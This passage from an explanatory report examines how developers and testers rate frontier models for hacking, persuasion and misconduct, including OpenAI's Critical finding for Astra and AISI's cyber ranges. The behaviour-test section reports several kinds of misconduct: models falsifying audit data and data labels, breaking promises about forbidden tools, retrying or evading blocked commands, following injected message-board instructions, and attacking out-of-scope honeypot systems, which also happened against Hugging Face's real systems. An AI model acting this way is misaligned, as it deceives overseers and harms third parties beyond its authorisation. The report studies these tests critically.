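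A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills. The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Because the steps form a chain, an average of 16 does not show that a model lacks the skills for later steps, which it may never have reached. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts found in well-protected networks.

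### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a Critical threshold for hacking ability, above the High level at which OpenAI had placed Sol. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits use flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and hardened systems have extra protections against attack. A model also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

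On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. "Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence more than the model, and a company that had run no tests could truthfully say it. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also began monitoring the reasoning and actions of every agent running on Astra, including during training, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

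On September 1, OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Under the firmer finding, release required protection against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, as well as tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

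An earlier incident, not the Critical finding, led to one of that summer's delays. During a hacking test, OpenAI models with reduced refusals had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, although Astra had not been involved in the incident.

OpenAI explained the September finding more plainly, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the condition it paraphrases. It replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems", omits the reference to all severity levels, and leaves room for occasional human intervention. The explanation could therefore be true even if Astra does not meet the condition as written.

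### The evidence for "meets"

The 100 per cent score on ExploitBench adds little support to the claim that the model can attack real systems. Even without contamination, the score would not satisfy the first condition, because every flaw in the benchmark is already known and the model receives a description of it.

OpenAI's refreshed version is better evidence. Its 20 high-severity V8 flaws were disclosed after Astra's training data ends, so the model cannot have memorised them. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved full control far more often than Sol, with far less output. Twenty flaws are enough to show a large gap between two models. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. The first condition requires discoveries of this kind, but these two came from a benchmark built around a single browser component. In the original ExploitBench, at least, V8 does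 not run inside a full browser with all its protections.

The strongest evidence in the card comes from long runs against current products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it use up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser run, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the protections in the version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. This second success answers the objection that the first target was easier to attack than an ordinary user's browser. The claim "without human intervention" is still slightly doubtful, because people noticed the problem and set the new task, but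 an attacker could easily do the same by trying the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser.

In the operating-system run, Astra took 12 hours to develop an attack that turns an ordinary user's rights into full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need some access to that machine. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that Astra had combined several flaws in the attack, but the card says it found several and used one. The attack worked either way, but outsiders cannot check which account is right because OpenAI is withholding the details until the makers can fix the flaws.

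OpenAI mentions "several" such evaluations and describes these two. It does not say how many targets it tried in all, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the two successes.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives the total number of challenges as well as the number solved. Its FrontierCyber suite consists of objectives against current software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for Sol. Some challenges can be solved with known flaws, so 86 is not a count of new discoveries. Astra also found several zero-days of widely varying severity. One allowed the takeover of a widely used database server. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

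Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard. Sol's success rate rose slightly across the same levels, from 14 to 15 to 17 per cent. Irregular's predictions therefore match the real difficulty for these models only loosely. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, but this result should be read with care, both because the predictions are loose and because seven is a small number. If the outcomes were independent, a model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time.

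Irregular's more important negative finding is that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one browser challenge, for example, Astra took control of the part that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines such an intrusion. On an ordinary browser, the attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

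Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's success against a complete browser. The two organisations may use "hardened" differently, and Irregular does not define "fully hardened". OpenAI's run may also have had more resources, but Irregular does not report how much time or how many agents it allowed. If resources explain the difference, Irregular's result shows what Astra achieves with fewer resources, not the most it can do.

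### Whether "many" and "hardened" are satisfied

The conditions don't specify a number for "many" or a test for "hardened". OpenAI describes two targets as hardened, the stable browser and the operating system, and billions of people depend on products of these two kinds. Irregular's results also cover databases, phones and browsers, but Irregular says none of these targets was fully hardened. The public evidence of September supports "some" better than "many" if only fully hardened targets count, but "many" is a fair description if any well-protected product in wide use counts, as in OpenAI's paraphrase.

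A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and the second does not contain the word "many". But it requires an end-to-end attack, and an exploit for one program is only part of such an attack. The closest evidence in the card comes from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long, multi-stage attacks. Astra solved 9 of its 10 scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts, up from 27 per cent for Sol. Irregular does not claim that these scenarios involve hardened targets or require novel strategies.

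Neither condition requires a model to avoid detection, and the card contains little evidence that Astra is good at it. Irregular's set of 22 smaller tasks includes a category called evasion, presumably of defensive tools. Astra averaged 52 per cent in this category and Sol 51, while Astra reached 100 per cent in the other two. A model can therefore qualify as Critical even if a competent security team would probably catch it.

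OpenAI wrote the conditions, decided what their words mean, chose the hardened targets, supervised the runs and drew the conclusion. In this case it chose the reading that delayed it by several weeks and obliged it to restrict the product. A doubtful "meets" is less worrying than a doubtful "does not meet", because a mistaken "meets" leads to safeguards the model did not need. But a developer with the same freedom could read "many" more strictly next time, given the same evidence.

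### The UK's hardest simulated network

Three months after the release, AISI, a government body, published stronger evidence for the second condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

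The models had one goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no instructions on how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the headlines is the time of the fastest run.

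Twelve successes in 12 runs would be plausible even if the true success rate on this network were as low as 78 per cent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The models are therefore reliable on Zero Energy. But all 23 successes came from this one network, so they are weak evidence about how many other networks the models could break into.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

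The models also started closer to the goal than AISI had intended. An error in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The runs therefore did not test breaking in from outside, which is part of an end-to-end attack. The result is still relevant to attackers who have got inside by other means, such as a stolen password. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

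Zero Energy was also harder to attack than many real networks in some ways, because it had no forgotten old systems and no employees to deceive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many networks in use. So the use of a simulation is not enough reason to discount the result. The test may overstate the risk to a company with alert defenders and understate it for one with neglected systems and nobody monitoring them.

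AISI concluded that its findings support the Critical rating for both models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). That is a reasonable reading of the second condition, since the models had only a broad goal, the target was hardened in most respects, and the models devised new techniques. However, the test does not fully meet the "end-to-end" requirement because of the models' starting position. The test came too late to inform OpenAI's decision in September, but it makes the rating look better founded than the evidence published at the time did.

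### From capability to attacks

Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A successful test leads to actual harm only if someone wants to attack, can get the model to cooperate, and reaches a victim whose defences fail.

Evidence on actual attacks comes from a different source, the NCSC, which reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some of these attacks broke into systems or made services unavailable. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The attacks exploited no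 new flaws, but they had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

The weaknesses were mostly mundane. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions easily guessed passwords and problems left by years of neglected maintenance, which automated tools can now find in minutes. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne similarly attributes the incidents he expects in the coming months to long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, not to new kinds of attack invented by AI.

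Astra was also released in September, but the timing is poor evidence that it caused the rise. Its Critical rating is based on its ability to find unknown flaws and invent new strategies, and the NCSC saw neither in these attacks. Free, open tools for automated intrusion, such as Artex and Cairn, had appeared during the year and are a more direct explanation. Some attackers may have reached closed models through the resellers, but exploiting weak passwords does not require a model as capable as Astra.

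The number of attacks can therefore change independently of capability ratings. A model well below Critical can contribute to many attacks if it is cheap, unrestricted and good enough for routine work, while a Critical model may contribute to few if its safeguards hold and attackers have easier options. The rise in attacks since September does not show that Astra's rating was right, nor would a fall show that it was too high.

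The total number of attacks is also an imprecise measure of AI's effect. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year covered by its latest review, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Those figures include attacks with and without AI, and most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak credentials or deception. Estimating the harm due to AI would require knowing how many of the attacks would have failed or never happened without it.

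NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. How soon these actors can use abilities like Astra's depends partly on open models, which come without a developer's monitoring or account bans. In its 2025 tests, AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. However, AISI warned that this does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that began with Claude Mythos Preview.

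## Persuasion experiments and the claim of influence

In a hacking test, a developer can check whether the model got into a machine. To show that a model can influence people, the developer has to measure a change in the people, whose opinions also shift for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers run randomised experiments to separate the model's effect from those other causes.

### How a persuasion experiment works

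Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and are then randomly assigned to groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group chats about something unrelated or watches an unrelated video. Many studies add a group that reads or hears a person's case for the statement. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some studies repeat the rating weeks or months later.

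Each participant has two possible final ratings, *Y*(1) after the persuasive conversation and *Y*(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over all participants. Nobody can observe both ratings for the same person, so researchers estimate the effect as

average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group.

If the two groups finish at 58 and 50, the estimate is 8 points. Ratings taken before the conversation make the estimate more precise because they account for much of the variation between people.

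Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so any later difference comes from the treatment or from chance. The groups may no longer be alike if more people drop out of one than another. Random assignment also can't make paid volunteers resemble voters or isolate which feature of the treatment caused the effect. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The conversations were more persuasive than the video in this experiment, but a person given the same seven turns might have been too.

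Results from different studies can also be in different units. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported the policy, whereas many other studies average ratings on a scale. If everyone in a group moved from 48 to 53 out of 100, the average would rise by 5 points, but the share of people above the midpoint would rise from 0% to 100%.

Some developers have instead asked people how persuasive a text seems, which is cheaper. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for basing o1's "medium" rating for political persuasion mainly on such impressions, which rarely correlate with real changes of opinion.

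### The "Medium" label for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, bases its persuasion results on measured opinions. In the text experiments, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI articles and chatbots were not more persuasive than the human articles in aggregate, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons.

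The meaning of the AI's three wins in 12 comparisons depends on what counted as a win, which is not defined in the card. If a win means a higher average by any margin, an AI exactly as persuasive as the human writers would win about six comparisons, and would win three or fewer only 7 per cent of the time. Three wins would then suggest that the AI was the weaker persuader. If a win instead means a statistically significant lead, by a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, chance alone would produce 0.6 wins on average, and three or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so three wins would be some evidence of a real advantage on certain topics.

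Both calculations assume that the comparisons were independent, which they probably weren't. If a GPT-4o article and a GPT-4o chatbot on the same topic were both compared with the same human article, one weak human article could explain two of the three wins. Either way, reporting only the three topics would have been misleading, and OpenAI was right to report the aggregate as well.

For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races and measured shifts in hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with people. These ratios support OpenAI's statement that the voice model was not more persuasive than a human, but they don't establish that it was less persuasive, because the card's text gives neither the underlying effects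 nor their margins of error. If human clips had moved opinion by 5 points and AI clips by 3.9, each with a standard error of 1 point, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 per cent for the AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for the clips. Both are close to zero, but the text has no one-week figures for the human speakers, so readers cannot tell whether the AI's influence faded faster than theirs.

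OpenAI registered its thresholds before the study, so it couldn't change them after seeing the results. It classified voice as Low and found that text "marginally" crossed into Medium. The card doesn't give the threshold for text. Medium is a reasonable label if GPT-4o only had to roughly match professional writers, but an odd one if it had to surpass them.

OpenAI's rules at the time set a model's overall rating to its highest score in any category. GPT-4o scored Low on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, so the marginal result for text persuasion was enough to raise its overall rating to Medium. This did not affect the model's release, because the rules blocked it only for scores above Medium. Samadi observes that a category like "Medium" spreads more easily in public than the qualification "marginally".

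### What later experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.8. The two versions are about the same size but differ in the later stages of their training. A persuasion score in a system card therefore applies to the version tested, and an update under the same name can make it out of date.

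After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, whereas the GPT-4o card reported almost no effect after a week. The topic may explain part of this difference, since a party preference is probably harder to change than a view on a single policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues that are consistent with this explanation. Chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 moved support by only 2 to 3 points, while chatbots arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had double-digit effects. A claim that a model moves opinion by 10 points is therefore incomplete unless it includes the topic.

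Findings on how AI compares with human persuaders have changed more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, without telling participants which kind of partner they had. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

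Most of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This may also help explain GPT-4o's voice results, since a model speaking at a normal pace cannot say many more words per minute than a person.

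In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A headline could accurately report either 12.9 or 1.9 points, but the choice would greatly change readers' impression of how much influence the models have.

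### Facts, true and false

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic prompt to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average. Training mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would persuade best, and used it to choose a small open model's replies, which raised that model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A low persuasion score for an untuned model is therefore weak evidence about what a determined group could build.

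Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

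In the contest with experts, participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false, so it offered little protection against false claims. Warnings may not help much either. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports on conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Removing the facts from the AI's arguments weakened the effect. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken it, although the result is compatible with a loss of about 6 points.

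The most persuasive prompt also varies between models. Chen and colleagues reused the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 experiments and found that it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while slightly raising the effects of the other three models they tested. A developer that tested its model only with the prompt that had done best in earlier research could therefore seriously underestimate how persuasive the model can be.

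### Changing minds and prompting action

Political influence often means getting people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions on a separate website, using their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

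The conditions that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this figure alone does not show that the effects are unrelated. But the facts-and-evidence strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the signatures it won came from people who already had. A system card that ranks models by how far they move opinions may therefore misrank how well they mobilise supporters.

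Donations show a similar pattern of large immediate effects that persist poorly. In the contest with experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

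### From a survey to an electorate

An experiment measures the effect on people who have agreed, usually for pay, to hold the conversation. The effect on a population depends on at least four more factors. A rough estimate is

population effect = *s* × *e* × *w* × *d* × *c*.

*s* is the survey effect and *e* is the share of the population that gets the chance to have the conversation (exposure). *w* is the share of those people willing to listen, *d* is the share of the effect that remains when it matters, and *c* is the share that remains after people hear competing messages.

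The table applies this to an invented country with 10 million voters and a chatbot that raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points in a survey. In one case, a campaign advertises the chatbot a month before a vote. In the other, the same arguments appear in an assistant that many voters already use.

| Factor | Advertised chatbot | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Survey effect | 10 points | 10 points |
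| Exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Willingness to listen | 1% | 40% |
| Effect left on polling day | 40% | 100% |
| Effect left after competing messages | 50% | 50% |
| Effect on all voters | 0.01 points | 1 point |
| Net change in supporters | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Both columns have the same survey result, but the effect on the electorate differs a hundredfold. If the chatbot were twice as persuasive, the advertising campaign would gain only 1,000 more voters.

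Two of the numbers for the advertised chatbot have some basis in evidence. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. The 40 per cent for decay is close to the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month. The 100 per cent for the everyday assistant is much more speculative. It rests on the assumption that repeated conversations keep the effect from fading, which the paper on the contest with experts lists as a question for future work.

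The formula also assumes that people who choose to talk to the chatbot respond like paid participants. If most of these people already agree with the chatbot, the campaign will change few minds, though it may still get more of its supporters to act. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an influence operation by itself. A model that could do this would add to the danger mainly by raising exposure, even if its messages were no more persuasive than a person's.

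Estimates of the cost of persuasion are very sensitive to their assumptions. Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They had asked 12 experts how much of the advertisements' effect in surveys would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, and did not discount the chatbot's effect. With the median answer, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter (5 cents per viewing, divided by 14 per cent of a 5-point effect), making the chatbot seven to ten times as expensive. Newer chatbots outperform campaign videos by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3 in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, which is not enough to offset that difference. This does not change the main conclusion of the 2025 cost study, that reaching voters was the bottleneck for chatbots.

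### What developers' rules make of the result

In 2024, a high enough persuasion score could have delayed an OpenAI release until safeguards lowered the score. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Samadi lists the current framework's categories as biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can still restrict political uses of its models through other policies, but a persuasion score no longer triggers the framework's safeguards.

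Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) explains the method behind the results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. It treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them.

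The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, others talked to a model that had only the hidden goal, and a control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics, which is evidence of propensity, and how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour, which is evidence of capability. More frequent manipulation did not consistently predict more success, so neither measure can replace the other. The results also differed between countries and subjects, so it is risky to clear a model for use in health based on a test about public policy.

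The capability measure counts every change of belief, whether the model used honest arguments or tricks, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Attributing a change to manipulation would require showing that participants' beliefs would have changed less if the model had argued honestly.

Suppose a new model repeats the result against elite debaters and moves opinion 4.6 points further than they do. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, this would have counted towards a persuasion score and might have delayed the release. Under OpenAI's current framework, it would do neither. Under a rule about manipulation, the size of the lead matters less than how the model achieved it. If the model won by quickly presenting true and relevant facts, this would count as rational persuasion under the definition used by Akbulut and colleagues, even if it swayed millions of people.

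The false claims make such a case hard to classify. In the most persuasive configurations of the 2025 experiments, about 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate. Misrepresentation counts as manipulation only if it is deliberate, and a fact-check can show that a claim is false but not why the model made it. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act instead prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm on participants, so a developer would have to infer it from smaller effects, such as a changed opinion or a few pence given to charity.

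## Behaviour tests, and what zero failures shows

Most hacking and persuasion tests measure what a model can do when told to try. A behaviour test lets the model choose how to act and records what it does, so the result is evidence of its propensity, or what it tends to do. Developers use these tests to look for deception, rule-breaking and overreach (going beyond what the user authorised). A well-behaved model may produce no failures, but that result is harder to interpret than it seems.

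### How developers build the tests

Testers first have to define misconduct as something a grader can recognise in a record of the model's words and actions. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research counted "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Testers then create a situation in which misconduct would help the model reach a goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in such situations GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and sometimes broke an explicit promise not to use forbidden tools.

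In the Auto-review test for GPT-6 Astra, each run begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe. Astra may stop or look for a safer method. It fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the blocking system. The Respecting Warnings test is similar, but the obstacle, such as an "access denied" error, comes from the working environment. In a third test, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The table gives OpenAI's failure rates for five tests, including a honeypot test described below.

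| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Retrying or evading a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting Warnings | Looking for a way around the obstacle | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking systems outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, with the default policy on asking for approval | Any unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 8.0% | 3.0% |

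These situations are not a random sample of a model's work. OpenAI revised the message board repeatedly until it drew out the behaviour, so the 52 per cent does not mean that Sol obeys half of the stray instructions it encounters in ordinary use. A result of zero failures depends just as much on the test. Apollo found that the goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was, and a real user may write instructions that no tester tried.

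A test with no failures can show some after a small change. In the workplace tasks, Astra never disrupted a service when it ran without the approval policy. With the policy, which is meant to make it more careful, it did so in 0.3 per cent of runs. The policy probably did no harm. If each condition had a few hundred runs, chance could easily produce no failures in one and a single failure in the other.

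### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how high a failure rate could be when a test has found no failures. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, and so

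*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero failures in 1,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified no labels. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the falsification rate in the control condition is 3/20,000, or 0.015 per cent. At the baseline rate, about 34 of the control runs would have contained false labels, so the explanation almost certainly changed Astra's behaviour.

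The bound assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Runs that start afresh from the same prompt are nearly independent, unlike those in AISI's July incident, where later agents reused earlier agents' accounts. Shared wording can also break the assumption. Suppose the 20,000 runs were 200 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the model either always or never failed on a given prompt. The test would then contain only 200 independent trials, and the bound would be 1.5 per cent, a hundred times higher.

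The bound also assumes that the runs represent the cases it is supposed to cover, and no number of extra runs can make up for a failure of this assumption. Apollo's control runs represent one labelling task with an explanation of why accuracy matters. Without the explanation, Astra's failure rate was 11 times the bound. A claim about a model's behaviour in general depends on how many different situations it has faced. If a model behaved perfectly in six situations drawn at random from everyday use, it could still misbehave in up to 39 per cent of such situations. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few trials.)

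### The honeypot result and its revised wording

OpenAI built a honeypot test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark where the model has to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. As bait, it planted a second copy of the flag in the infrastructure around the test, which the model had no authority to attack. Stealing this copy takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central.

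At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol and 0 per cent for Astra on what appears to be the same test, perhaps with different settings.

The card's text does not give the number of runs, but a success rate of 1.3 per cent requires at least 75. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate in this test is at most 4 per cent. The improvement over Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

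On September 9, 2026, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card to warn that seeing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. OpenAI says readers should weigh the zero-failure results against the failures that remain, the signs that Astra recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. It adds that the honeypot test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it involves only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

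The narrower wording is justified because the honeypot result did not predict even which model would do better in a closely related test. In AISI's simulated out-of-scope test, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol.

A critic on the forum LessWrong goes further in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, arguing that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had the strongest reason to focus its training, and improved only two- to threefold on realistic workplace tasks. The critic takes this as a sign that OpenAI fixed individual failures without fixing their cause.

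The pattern is real, but weaker than the post suggests. In the workplace tasks without the approval policy, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent for Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. The post also gives Sol's rate of falsifying labels as 0.36 per cent, when it was 36 per cent, and so misses one of the largest improvements. A general improvement in judgement could produce the same pattern, because flagrant violations, such as attacking someone else's server, are likely to disappear before borderline ones. OpenAI states that it built no honeypot training environments to target this test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. We cannot tell from the published results which explanation is right.

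### Replaying 54,218 tasks

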